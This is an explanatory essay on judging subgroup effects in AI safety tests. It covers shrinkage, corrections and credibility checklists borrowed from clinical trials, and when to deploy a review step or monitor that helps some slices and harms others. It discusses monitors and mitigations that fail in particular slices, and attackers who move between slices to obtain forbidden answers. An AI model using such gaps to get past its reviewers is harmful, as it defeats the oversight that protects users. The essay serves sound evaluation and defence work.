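| Using a micropipette | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that assumes AI's effects on the five tasks come from a common distribution and allows participants to differ in skill. For success in all three core tasks, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) and a 78% probability that AI helps.

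The raw ratio for that outcome was 0.79, so the model reversed the direction of the effect. The reversal is understandable because the raw ratio is based on nine successes, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, while the model also uses the many more successes in individual tasks.

Hong and colleagues' other pooled figure, 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), is a prediction for a new task of the same kind. It suggests that AI would make novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, although it could also hinder them slightly. They conclude that AI probably does not make success on a typical task more than 2.6 times as likely.

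That upper limit depends a good deal on the model's assumptions. On a log scale, the joint test statistic for differences between slices is about 2.9 for the five ratios, and its expected value is 4 if AI has the same effect on every task. The trial therefore provides little information about t, and a sixth task could differ more than these five do.

The researchers chose their statistical model by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting. The chosen model scored −309.0, hardly better than the −310.8 of a model that treated AI's effect on each task separately (higher is better). The tasks also depended on one another, since participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. And the estimate applies to the AI models of mid-2025; today's are far more capable.

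### Hierarchical models for AI tests

Evaluators can fit such models with the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software, which analyses logs from Inspect, the institute's framework for running AI tests. The accompanying paper, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Its statistical model shrinks each benchmark score toward the AI model's score for that domain, and each domain score toward the AI model's overall score. With 257 to 3,498 questions per benchmark, the estimates moved only slightly. The two differences that were significant in ordinary tests, both in GPT-4o's favour, remained clear.

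This example shrinks scores, but to study a mitigation, evaluators have to include its effect as a separate term that can vary between slices, like the product terms in the earlier regression, and shrink that term.

The mean in a hierarchical model is usually not the aggregate effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Its average over all the questions was about 78%, but the hierarchical model put its overall performance midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues regard the higher figure as an overestimate, but it seems fairer to say that the hierarchical estimate describes performance in a typical domain, while the 78% describes performance on this mix of questions.

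HiBayES is Bayesian, so it needs a prior for t, which is how plausible each value is before seeing the data. In the two-domain example, the prior gives a 95% probability that t is below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 5 percentage points for rates near 50%. The two domains differed by 37 points. Thousands of questions were enough to override the prior, but with 40 requests per arm, such a narrow prior would pull almost any slice effect to the mean. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior to check that they look plausible, and an evaluator should do the same for the mitigation's effects.

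One of the paper's rules could mislead evaluators. It treats two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies inside the other's. A tiny subgroup has a very wide interval, which will often contain the other, so the rule would count a shortage of data as evidence of equivalence. An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance avoids this.

Not all tool builders favour Bayesian methods. Arawjo chose conventional confidence intervals and tests for the evalstats software, but acknowledged that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods.

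### Too few slices to estimate the spread

The formula uses t, which can be estimated only roughly from a handful of slices. If the mitigation has the same effect in all 12 slices and each standard error is 6 pp, the standard deviation of the measured effects will fall between 3.5 and 8.5 pp in 95% of tests. At the upper end, the evaluators would estimate t at 6 pp when it is really zero, and the best slice would keep half its apparent gain. If t really is 6 pp, about one test in ten will instead give an estimate of zero, and every slice's estimate will be pulled all the way to the average.

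The same problem appears in real data. Gringras estimated how reliable a single overall safety score would be, using a coefficient with the same form as the shrinkage share (true variance divided by the sum of true variance and error variance). The estimate was 0.25, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

A Bayesian analysis can at least average over the plausible values of t instead of relying on one. *Consistent Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis on subgroup specific effects and interactions* (Panaro, Röver and Friede, 2025) recommends this for combining a small number of clinical trials, with a weakly informative prior that makes only extreme values of t unlikely. With few slices, the prior still affects the answer, so evaluators should try several priors and report how much the slice estimates change.

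Panaro and colleagues also describe a problem with pooling subgroup results from several studies. In trials of drugs for multiple sclerosis, patients with less disability seemed to benefit more. When the researchers pooled the results by subgroup, the relapse-rate ratio (the rate on the drug divided by the rate without it) was 1.26 times as high in more disabled patients. When they compared the subgroups within each trial and then pooled the comparisons, the figure was 1.35. The two figures can differ because the trials had different mixes of patients. An evaluator combining several AI tests should calculate the difference between slices within each test before pooling the results.

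### A rare harm can disappear

Suppose the review step has no effect in 11 languages and raises violations by 15 pp in a twelfth, with a standard error of 6 pp in each. Evaluators who estimate t from the test will typically get about 4.3 pp. Even if they measure the harm exactly right, shrinkage changes the estimate from −15 pp to about −6 pp. The interval then runs from −13 to +1 pp, whereas without shrinkage it runs from −27 to −3 pp and excludes zero. Shrinkage treats most of the harm as chance because the other 11 languages make large effects look rare.

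Assuming a bell curve is part of why extreme subgroup estimates shrink so much, since it leaves little room for one extreme subgroup among many ordinary ones. A distribution with heavier tails shrinks extreme estimates less. Luettgau and colleagues had to replace a standard assumption for a similar reason on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks. On most tasks, the AI models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so the researchers used a statistical model that gives each task its own success rate.

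For safety tests, the simplest precaution is to report the original estimates alongside the shrunken ones and to collect more data on any subgroup whose original estimate suggests serious harm.

### Slices that do not belong together

Shrinking Opus 4.6's result toward Llama 4's makes sense only if the evaluators had no reason, before the test, to expect the mitigation to work better on one than on the other. Statisticians call such subgroups exchangeable. Languages often aren't exchangeable. If 11 of the 12 languages have plenty of training data and Swahili has little, the average effect in the other 11 may be a poor estimate of the effect in Swahili.

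Evaluators can instead shrink each slice toward the average of similar slices, or toward a prediction based on some known feature. But a bad prediction adds error of its own. For example, the earlier equation that predicts map-reduce's effect on sycophancy from a model's starting score predicts a loss of about 11 pp for GPT-5.2, the best-scoring model, but the measured effect was a gain of 3.3 pp. Shrinking toward the equation would pull GPT-5.2's estimate away from that gain and toward a loss.

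### Shrinkage or a corrected p-value?

Unlike shrinkage, a p-value correction leaves each estimate unchanged, so if the Swahili gain passes a Bonferroni correction, the reported figure is probably still exaggerated.

Bonferroni gets stricter as the number of slices grows, whatever the data look like, while shrinkage gets stricter as t falls. Extra slices help shrinkage because they make t easier to estimate. With 12 slices and a standard error of 6 pp, a gain must exceed 17 pp to pass Bonferroni. After shrinkage toward a mean of zero, the 95% interval excludes zero only if the measured gain exceeds 26 pp when t is 3 pp, or 13 pp when t is 12 pp.

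Luettgau and colleagues write that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Skipping the correction is reasonable if the model describes the slices well, but it does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate. If the mitigation does nothing and the evaluators wrongly assume that t is 12 pp, they have about a 29% chance of finding at least one false effect among the 12 slices. Holm's method keeps that chance to at most 5% without any assumption about t. An evaluator could therefore use Holm's method to decide whether to claim a gain in Swahili, and the shrunken estimate to say how large the gain probably is.

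## Which criteria make a subgroup result credible, and how do the AI cases score?

Corrected p-values and shrunken estimates use only the numbers from the test itself. The credibility of a subgroup effect also depends on whether anyone predicted it and whether earlier studies found it. Medical researchers have built checklists for judging this, and one of the newer ones is ICEMAN, the Instrument for Assessing the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses ("effect modification" is another name for an interaction). *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* (Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for randomised trials and a plan to apply it to trials of targeted cancer drugs.

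ICEMAN has five questions, each with four possible answers that run roughly from a definite no to a definite yes. In Schandelmaier and colleagues' plan, two people answer separately, settle their disagreements and rate the claim's overall credibility on a continuous scale from very low to high. Missing information lowers the rating, for example when researchers don't say how many subgroups they examined.

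### The five questions

The first ICEMAN criterion is whether the researchers correctly predicted, before the trial, which subgroup would benefit more. A chance difference matches a prediction only half the time, and a written prediction stops researchers from fitting an explanation to the result afterwards. Sometimes the prediction comes from biology. The bowel cancer drug panitumumab blocks a receptor that sends its signal through proteins made by the RAS genes, so a mutation in those genes might change how well the drug works. In one trial, the hazard ratio for death was 0.78 in patients without a RAS mutation and 1.25 in patients with one (interaction p = 0.01). In an AI test, the prediction has to name both the slice and the direction, for example that the review step will help more in Swahili than in English.

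The second question is whether earlier evidence supports the subgroup result. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) used ICEMAN to rate published claims, and counted earlier evidence as strong only if a related randomised trial had found a significant interaction. It counted a non-significant interaction, or a result from a different kind of patient, as limited evidence. For an AI mitigation, strong evidence would be an earlier test of the same mitigation on the same slice with other requests. A result from an older version of the model is closer to limited evidence, because it resembles a result from a different kind of patient.

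The third criterion is the interaction test, with stricter thresholds than usual. In Sherry and colleagues' survey, chance counted as an unlikely explanation only if the p-value was 0.005 or less, and a value between 0.005 and 0.01 earned partial credit. This criterion applies unchanged to AI tests, as long as the standard errors account for several models answering the same questions.

The next ICEMAN question is whether the researchers tested only a few features or adjusted their analysis for the number tested. An AI evaluator should count models, languages, topics, and any alternative prompts or scoring methods toward that number.

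The last question applies only to continuous features, such as age. Researchers who try several age limits and keep the most striking one are running many tests while reporting one. The piracetam investigators did something similar when they moved their cutoff from six hours to seven. AI tests also have continuous features, such as conversation length or model size. An evaluator can put the number itself into the regression or fix the cutoff in advance. The same caution applies to categories created after seeing the results, such as "languages with little training data".

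### What an older list adds

Sun, Briel and colleagues (2009), in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, give eleven criteria, seven from earlier guides and four new ones. ICEMAN's developers had an expert panel and tested their questions on users, which earlier lists mostly lacked. But the five questions leave out several of the older criteria that are useful for AI tests:

- The feature that defines the subgroup existed before treatment began. Sorting requests by how the assistant behaved under review breaks this rule.
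- The comparison is within one study. If one paper tests a mitigation on model A and another tests it on model B, the difference between the results also includes differences in questions and scoring.
- The interaction is independent of other subgroup effects. If most of the Swahili requests are about passwords, an apparent language effect may be a topic effect.
- The difference is large.
- Closely related outcomes show the same pattern.

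### How cancer trials score

Sherry and colleagues searched a trial registry and found 785 published phase 3 cancer trials, the large late-stage trials that usually decide whether a treatment comes into use. Of these, 379, published between 2004 and 2020, presented subgroup analyses. The typical trial tested nine subgroup effects. Only one of the 379 corrected for the number of tests, and 65 reported an interaction test.

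Sherry and colleagues assessed 101 claims, from 55 trials, that a treatment worked differently in different patients. They rated the credibility of 69 claims as low, 25 as very low, 7 as moderate and none as high. The trial researchers had definitely or probably predicted the direction of the difference correctly for 7 claims, and strong earlier evidence supported 9. Only 5 claims had an interaction p-value of 0.01 or less. For 78, the trial researchers had tested more than ten features without correction or had called the analysis exploratory.

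The trials tested 4,148 subgroup effects. If no treatment's effect had differed between subgroups, and the researchers had run an interaction test each time, about 207 tests would have been significant by chance. The researchers claimed only half that many subgroup effects, so the number of claims is no evidence that any of the effects were real.

A low rating doesn't show that a claim is false, since poor reporting alone can cause a low rating. Sherry and colleagues also had one reviewer evaluate the claimed effects, whereas Schandelmaier and colleagues planned for two. Most of the trials claimed no subgroup effect, and their researchers may have presented subgroups only to check that the treatment worked similarly for everyone.

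Trials that missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than trials that met it. Their subgroup claims were also more likely to lack an interaction test (odds ratio 4.47, 95% interval 1.42 to 15.55). ARTIST, one of these trials, compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus radiotherapy after surgery for stomach cancer. It found no difference overall but a possible benefit from radiotherapy in patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The investigators had neither run an interaction test nor corrected for multiple comparisons, and a second trial in such patients found no benefit.

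### MERIT-HF

A subgroup claim can remain undecided even when the interaction p-value is small. The MERIT-HF trial tested the heart drug metoprolol against a placebo in 3,991 people with chronic heart failure, and the investigators stopped it early because the drug clearly reduced deaths. But patients in the United States, about a quarter of the total, seemed not to benefit. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* gives a hazard ratio for death of 1.05 in the US (95% interval 0.71 to 1.56) and 0.55 elsewhere (0.43 to 0.70). The American regulator tested the interaction after seeing the US result and got a p-value of 0.003.

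That p-value meets ICEMAN's strictest threshold and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 16 comparisons. An American regulator also had an obvious reason to look at American patients. But nobody had predicted the difference, and nobody knows how many other countries or kinds of patient would have received the same attention if their results had looked odd.

Sun and colleagues' criterion about related outcomes counts against the claim. When the investigators counted hospital stays as well as deaths, the drug's effect in US patients was consistent with its effect in the whole trial. The regulator approved the drug for US patients, with a label that describes the effect on deaths as apparently smaller in US patients and in women, and adds that "it is not known whether these represent true differences or chance effects".

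### Scoring three AI studies

The same questions apply to three of the AI results described earlier. The first is Gringras's finding that the map-reduce scaffold makes Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. The second is Fukui's finding that a safety instruction reduces harm among English-speaking agents and increases it among Japanese-speaking ones. The third is the pattern Srinivasan and colleagues found on the recommender task, where appointing a safety lead seemed to help some models and hurt Opus 4.1. They did not present this as a subgroup claim, but a reader could easily take it as one.

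| Question | Gringras | Fukui | Srinivasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction for this slice? | No. The plan predicted that models would differ, but not which would gain | No, although the index rose again in Japanese in the second study | No |
| Did earlier evidence point the same way? | Hardly. Earlier work showed that formats and scaffolds matter, not how these models would respond | Weakly. Safety training was known to work less well outside English, which suggests a smaller benefit, not a harm | Hardly. Earlier work had found that teams score lower, but not which models a safety lead helps |
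| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Yes (p < 10⁻³² for sycophancy) | Yes for the difference between languages (p ≈ 0.0003), less clearly for the harm in Japanese (p = 0.038) | No (5.5, with a threshold of 9.5) |
| Were there few comparisons, or a correction? | Yes. The result would survive any reasonable correction | Probably. The first study had two languages | No. There were about 120 comparisons, each judged at the 5% level |
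| Were cutoffs and groupings fixed in advance? | Does not apply to single models | Not for the later grouping of 16 languages | Does not apply to single models |
| Do related outcomes agree? | Unknown. Nobody has run map-reduce on open-ended versions of these questions | No. A second index rose in 15 of 16 languages | No. A similar role helped Opus 4.1 on another task |
| Overall credibility | Moderate | Low | Very low |

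The overall ratings are judgements, and another rater could reasonably move any of them by one step. In all three studies, the feature that defines the subgroups was fixed before the mitigation or scaffold was applied, and each comparison is made within a single study.

Registering a test is different from registering the direction of its effect, as Gringras's result shows. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypothesis that scaffolds affect some models differently from others, and the data overwhelmingly confirmed it. But the hypothesis did not specify which models would gain or lose. Five models can split into gainers and losers in 30 ways, and any of those patterns could have confirmed it, as could a benefit for every model that differed only in size. Gringras therefore correctly predicted that models would respond differently, but discovered only from the data that Opus gets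 worse and Llama gets better.

Gringras did register four more specific predictions, but they were about benchmarks. The first, that the critic would reduce sycophancy, was right. Gringras also predicted that scaffolds would make models answer "cannot tell" more often on ambiguous BBQ questions, but only the critic clearly did. The third prediction was that the critic would make models refuse more harmless requests, but the rise from 30.9% to 32.0% was not significant. The fourth was that scaffolds would leave TruthfulQA scores unchanged, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 percentage points. Gringras had thought carefully about the scaffolds and still got only one prediction in four right, so explanations that people invent after seeing the results deserve little trust.

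A low credibility rating seems too harsh for the opposite changes in Opus and Llama, even though nobody predicted them and little earlier evidence supports them. Predictions and earlier evidence matter so much in medicine largely because chance and selective reporting are usually plausible explanations, and here a gap of nine standard errors rules out both. The remaining doubts are about measurement. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Either fact could affect Opus differently from Llama. Gringras reports both problems and asks for a replication by an independent team whose software was built with a different model.

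Fukui's evidence is weaker. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.0003 for the difference between English and Japanese, which shows that the instruction works differently in the two languages. But the claim that it does harm in Japanese depends on the p-value of 0.038.

The 16-language study reports an interaction between two groups of languages with p = .0003. However, Fukui sorted the languages by whether the harm index had risen or fallen in the first stage. If the test includes first-stage runs, the sorting creates part of the difference. Fukui also ran a fairer check, comparing the effects with a measure that existed beforehand, a published index of how far a culture accepts unequal power. Without dividing the index into high and low, Fukui found a correlation of 0.47 (p = .064), which is suggestive at most.

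The second index in the table is meant to detect agents that talk about protection while withdrawing into private monologue. It uses the same three measures as the harm index, but adds protective talk and subtracts sexual content. On this index, the instruction made things worse almost everywhere, whether or not English is included, so the contrast between languages depends heavily on how one combines the measures.

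The Japanese reversal also did not hold across all three model families that Fukui tested, so anyone who cites it should name the model, Llama 3.3 70B, as well as the language.

The safety lead's apparent sign flip scores worst on these criteria. With a standard error of about 4.7 pp for each model, the joint test statistic for differences between the five models is about 5.5, barely above the 4 expected if the safety lead had the same effect on all of them. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried about a dozen ways of organising the team, on five models and two programming tasks, so a few odd results are to be expected by chance. On a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead got better ethics scores than a single agent, so a reader who had concluded that Opus 4.1 does not benefit from such a role would have been wrong about that task.

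On the sepsis task, however, the safety lead's effects on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.1 really did differ in size, although nobody predicted this. They were almost 80 percentage points apart. Scores can only run from 0 to 100%, which limits how noisy they can be, so with about 30 runs per set-up this gap must be more than four standard errors.

### Where models differ from patients

ICEMAN was designed for trials that are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Another placebo trial of metoprolol in American patients would have meant withholding a drug that had cut deaths elsewhere. AI evaluators rarely face that obstacle to repeating a test. They can also run the same model on the same question with and without the mitigation, whereas most clinical trials give each patient only one treatment.

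If the true changes in Opus and Llama are only half as large as Gringras measured, about 550 new questions would still give an 80% chance of detecting the loss on Opus, even without using the pairing between arms. Llama would need fewer. Map-reduce made about five calls per question in the runs that Gringras traced, so the test would take around 3,200 calls per model. By comparison, PRAISE-2, the trial that overturned the amlodipine subgroup result, enrolled 1,654 patients. Fukui's result would take more work to test. If the true effect in Japanese is half the measured one, each arm would need about 106 runs instead of 15, and each run has ten agents speaking 15 times.

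A replication needs new questions to test whether the effect extends beyond the original set, and for sycophancy a different author should write them. Gringras set most models to choose the most likely next word, so rerunning the old questions would give nearly the same answers and reproduce any quirk in the questions. Gringras's registered plan for the follow-up on reviewing instructions called for new questions, but all 600 came from the main study.

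A harder problem is that the tested models do not represent a wider population of models. A trial recruits hundreds of patients to learn about others like them. Gringras picked six models to cover six companies, and all five of Srinivasan and colleagues' models came from Anthropic. Asking so few models more questions would not provide evidence about models in general. This matters less to a company interested in one particular model, because it can test the model it will deploy, whereas doctors treat patients who were not in the trial.

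But AI systems change quickly. A developer may replace a model within months, whereas next year's patients will respond to a drug much as this year's did. Gringras tested versions from February 2026 and published the corrected analysis in October. On the sepsis task, the safety lead did not help Opus 4.1 but helped Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 a great deal. Even a carefully confirmed result for Opus 4.1 would have been a badly wrong guide to the next model in the series. Reports of a confirmed slice effect should therefore state the exact model version and test date, and evaluators should repeat the test when the model or its set-up changes.

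A confirmed cause of a mitigation's effect may hold for longer than a confirmed effect on one model. Across the five models in Gringras's sycophancy test, those that more often copied the user's politics, values or opinions into their sub-questions also tended to become more sycophantic under map-reduce (rank correlation 0.9). Gringras gives an approximate p-value of 0.037, but an exact count over the 120 possible orderings of five models gives 0.083. This evidence is weak and was found after the fact, but an evaluator could use it to register a prediction for a new model. Before scoring any answers, the evaluator would count how often the model's sub-questions repeat the user's opinions and write down whether map-reduce will make the model more or less sycophantic.

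## What should be deployed when a mitigation helps some and harms others?

Suppose the evaluators have confirmed that the review step cuts violations by 10 pp on single messages and raises them by 10 pp in long conversations. Each slice makes up half the traffic, and without review the assistant violates the policy on 20% of requests in both. The company can use the review step everywhere, nowhere, or only on single messages:

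| Where review runs | Violations, single messages | Violations, long conversations | Average | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Nowhere | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Single messages only | 10% | 20% | 15% | 20% |

Using the review step everywhere gives the same average as using it nowhere, and it requires an extra model call per answer. Using it only on single messages gains 10 percentage points on half the traffic, or 5 points overall. When the subgroups are different models, the company may also be able to send all requests to the model on which the review step works.

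### Why the gain from selective use looks too large

The 5 pp gain requires the company to know both effects exactly. In practice it has only estimates. If it switches review on wherever the estimate is positive, luck influences both the choice and the apparent gain. With 50 requests per arm in each slice, selective use would appear to gain 5.4 pp on average, but the true gain would average only about 4.0 pp because the evaluators would sometimes pick the wrong slice. With 500 requests per arm, the problem almost disappears.

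Splitting the data into many small subgroups exaggerates the apparent benefit of selective deployment. Suppose a mitigation has no effect and evaluators test it on 12 equal-sized subgroups, with 83 requests per arm in each. About half the subgroups will show a gain by chance, and using the mitigation only in those will appear to cut violations by about 2.5 percentage points overall.

The remedy is to choose the slices using some of the requests and measure the gain on the rest. Luck in the first set does not carry over to the second, so a useless mitigation will show no gain there on average. But this leaves fewer requests for choosing slices, which makes wrong choices more likely.

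*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied a review step for customer-service agents in simulated retail conversations. Each tool call, such as an order lookup, was randomly assigned either to be reviewed first by another model or to go ahead without review. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task, which measures usefulness more than safety. For an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5, review had almost no effect on average across all read-only calls, but a positive effect on calls that fetch a customer's account details.

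The 95% interval for the account-details calls excludes zero, but the researchers did not correct it for the number of groups of calls they examined. The same caution applies to their test on simulated phone tasks, where an agent running on GPT-5 nano scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6) when the reviewer checked its calls to one timestamp tool. That test included 49 groups, so we would expect about one significant gain by chance even if the review step were useless.

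Sawarni and colleagues also tried nine selective policies on the retail agent running on GPT-5 nano, with 456 new conversations for each policy. Each policy reviewed one type of call and let all others through. All nine had a positive estimated gain over never reviewing. New runs are especially useful for agents because reviewing one call can change what the agent does next. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a policy's gain by adding up the effects of single reviews, although that works for separate requests.

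### Recognising the slice in time

Selective use works only if the system can tell which slice a request belongs to before applying the mitigation. The company knows which model is answering, and a program can count the messages in a conversation. A user's intent is much harder to establish, since a worried parent and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question about a household chemical. Sawarni and colleagues could sort tool calls exactly, because each call names its tool. They point out that slices defined by meaning, such as moments when an agent proposes a harmful plan, would need a detector, perhaps another language model.

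A detector's mistakes reduce the gain. In the example with two equal slices, a detector that sorts 80% of the requests in each slice correctly would lower the gain from 5 pp to 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 3 pp. Mistakes matter more when the slice that benefits is small. If that slice holds a tenth of the requests and the detector is right 90% of the time in each slice, the mitigation gains 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9 pp in that slice and loses 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 pp in the other, so the net gain is zero.

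Evaluators should therefore test the detector and the mitigation together. People with bad intentions also have a reason to hide them, so a detector may do worse in use than on test requests.

### Average harm or the worst slice

If the company wants as few violations as possible, it should weight the effect in each slice by that slice's share of real traffic. When 80% of requests are single messages, reviewing everything gains 6 pp and reviewing only single messages gains 8 pp, so the restriction adds little. When 80% of requests come in long conversations, reviewing everything loses 6 pp, while reviewing only single messages gains 2 pp. If some violations do more damage than others, the weights should reflect that too.

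The average is a poor guide when people can choose their slice. Someone who fails to get a forbidden answer in one slice can try another, so the rate that matters for that person is the highest in any slice they can reach. Reviewing only single messages leaves that rate at 20%, the same as with no review, while reviewing everything raises it to 30%. The 5 pp average gain therefore does not help against a determined attacker until the company finds a mitigation that works in long conversations. Real traffic mixes attackers with ordinary users, so the company will usually need to look at both the average and the highest rate.

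In a deployment decision, each slice's violation rate after the mitigation matters more than how much the mitigation changed it. Suppose a mitigation raises violations from 1% to 4% in one slice and cuts them from 30% to 15% in another. It harms the first slice but halves the worst rate.

The worst violation rate measured in any slice is partly due to chance, as is the best measured gain. If 12 slices all have a true violation rate of 20% and evaluators test 83 requests in each, the highest measured rate will average about 27%. The worst slice needs a second test before anyone bases a decision on its result.

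### An overall guarantee that missed one group

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) describe a safety limit that holds on average but not in a small group. Intensive care monitors sound an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 71% of the alarms in the study's dataset were false. Syed and Yasaei's system can silence an alarm, let it sound or refer it for review. They wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of silenced alarms would be genuine.

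They tried many settings and corrected for the number tried. When they instead skipped the correction and picked the setting that silenced the most alarms while keeping the observed error rate within 5%, its error rate on new alarms exceeded 5% in two thirds of runs.

With the correction, about 3% of the silenced alarms were genuine, well within the limit. But about 6% of all alarms came without a usable pulse or blood-pressure signal. Silenced alarms in that group were 2.6 times as likely to be genuine (16 of 213, or 7.5%) as those with all the signals present (180 of 6,133, or 2.9%).

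Syed and Yasaei repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and these totals count the same alarms more than once, so the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Still, the group had the higher risk with every seed, and its risk exceeded the 5% limit with two of the three.

A group this small barely affects the overall rate. The overall rate would reach 5% only if nearly two thirds of those 213 silenced alarms were genuine.

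A separate guarantee for each group is possible in principle. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies when a team of debating models should act on its answer and when it should ask a person. The paper extends its guarantee to separate groups by dividing part of the error allowance among them. Each group must then pass a stricter test with less data. In the alarm study, the data for choosing a setting would have included only about two dozen silenced alarms without a pulse signal. Even if none of them had been genuine, the true rate of genuine alarms in that group could have been as high as about 12%.

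Syed and Yasaei mention a simpler solution, never silencing alarms in this group, which they call a policy decision rather than a statistical one. By their figures, about 3% of the silenced false alarms would sound again, along with 8% of the silenced genuine ones. That looks like a good trade, and the hospital could make it because the monitor already registers which signals are missing.

### Should signs of harm face the same correction as claims of benefit?

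Statisticians have given little attention to this question. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* reviewed 68 papers on subgroup methods. Only five dealt with safety in subgroups, and none dealt with it exclusively.

One argument for a lower bar is that correcting for multiple comparisons can hide real harms. Suppose the review step raises violations from 20% to 30% in one of 12 slices, with 83 requests per arm. An uncorrected test would detect this about a third of the time, and a Bonferroni-corrected test less than a tenth of the time. Another argument is that a missed harm reaches users, whereas a false warning requires the evaluators to run another batch of requests.

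The European Medicines Agency (EMA) favours requiring less evidence for warnings than for claims of benefit. Its *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) advises against correcting exploratory subgroup tests for multiple comparisons, because their purpose is to decide what to investigate further. It accepts shrinkage as a way to temper surprisingly good results, but not as a reason to dismiss a subgroup that does worse than average. A company also can't dismiss a bad result just because the subgroup analysis was unplanned.

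European regulators have acted on harms too rare to test for in any subgroup. Natalizumab cut relapses of multiple sclerosis by 68%, but three patients on the drug developed a serious brain infection and two of them died. Regulators restricted the drug to people with highly active disease, although they could not tell which patients were at risk of the infection.

However, warnings of harm that are not corrected for multiple comparisons are often false. A review step with no effect has a 26% chance of appearing harmful in at least one of 12 slices, the same as its chance of appearing beneficial in at least one. Even a review step that helps everywhere can look harmful in a few small slices, and a company that switches it off in those slices will expose users there to more violations.

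Acting on weak evidence of harm in a subgroup can also discourage people from examining subgroups. EMA's *Expert workshop on subgroup analysis* programme notes that some companies barely examine them in their applications, perhaps because they fear unfavourable results that may be false. An AI developer who expects a bad result in any subgroup to block a launch has the same reason to test few languages.

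How much evidence is needed to act on an apparent harm in a subgroup seems to depend on the action. Retesting the mitigation doesn't require correcting the result for multiple comparisons. Publicly claiming that the mitigation harms Swahili speakers, or permanently leaving it off for them, should require the same standard of evidence as claiming a benefit.

Until the retest is done, the company has to choose a setting for Swahili, and statistical significance is a poor guide to that choice. If causing a violation is as bad as preventing one is good, the company should follow its best estimate of the mitigation's effect in Swahili, even if that estimate is far from significant. Statistics can't settle whether causing a violation is worse than failing to prevent one, but someone who thinks it is would leave the mitigation off when the estimate is close to zero.

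### Two readings of one drug trial

Regulators disagreed about the same kind of choice after CAPRIE, a trial that compared clopidogrel with aspirin. The British authority accepted that clopidogrel was better for all patients, but the German authority accepted this only for patients with diseased leg arteries.

The overall p-value of 0.043 implies a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, or about 7.5 points for each of the trial's three patient groups if they were similar in size. The apparent 3.7% harm after a stroke is then only half a standard error from zero, and the 7.3% benefit after a heart attack is only about one, while the 23.8% benefit for diseased leg arteries is about three. Shrinkage would move the apparent harm to roughly no effect.

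Both decisions are defensible on these numbers. The British decision makes sense if the overall result is taken as the best guide to each group until a group clearly departs from it. The German decision makes sense if convincing evidence is required for each group separately. More analysis of the same data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the burden of proof.

The choice between restricting a mitigation to certain subgroups and relying on the overall result should depend partly on what happens if the restriction is wrong. A patient who could not get clopidogrel could still take aspirin, which also works. If the alternative to an AI mitigation is no safeguard at all, a wrong restriction does more harm, and the case for relying on the overall result is stronger.

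### What European and American regulators ask for

EMA's guideline sets different standards for different uses of subgroups. When a drug clearly works overall but seems to do worse in a subgroup, EMA may take that result seriously if it has a plausible biological explanation or appears in more than one trial. EMA treats interaction tests as a way to find such results and recommends a significance threshold looser than 5%, but says a p-value alone is not enough to justify a decision.

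Companies face a higher bar when they want approval for a subgroup because the benefits in the whole population do not convincingly outweigh the risks. EMA then usually expects all of the following:

- the subgroup is clinically meaningful, and normally the company singled it out before the trial
- there is a plausible mechanism for the difference
- the effect is larger than in the whole trial and meets the usual standard of evidence
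- other trials show the same pattern
- the company has weighed benefits and risks within the subgroup, including rare side effects seen only in other patients.

If the trial failed overall, the EMA normally wants another trial. In rare exceptions, the company also has to explain why a well-planned trial of a working drug failed and why a new trial is not feasible or not necessary. Such exceptions should rarely apply to AI mitigations.

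The US FDA discusses subgroups in several drafts, including the non-binding *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which it issued for comment in June. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA would consider consistency across subgroups when judging the strength of the supporting evidence. It might also accept a p-value above the usual threshold in some circumstances, and ask for stronger evidence than that threshold requires when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. The law firm McGuireWoods adds that a company relying on a single, highly persuasive trial would have to show consistent results across key subgroups.

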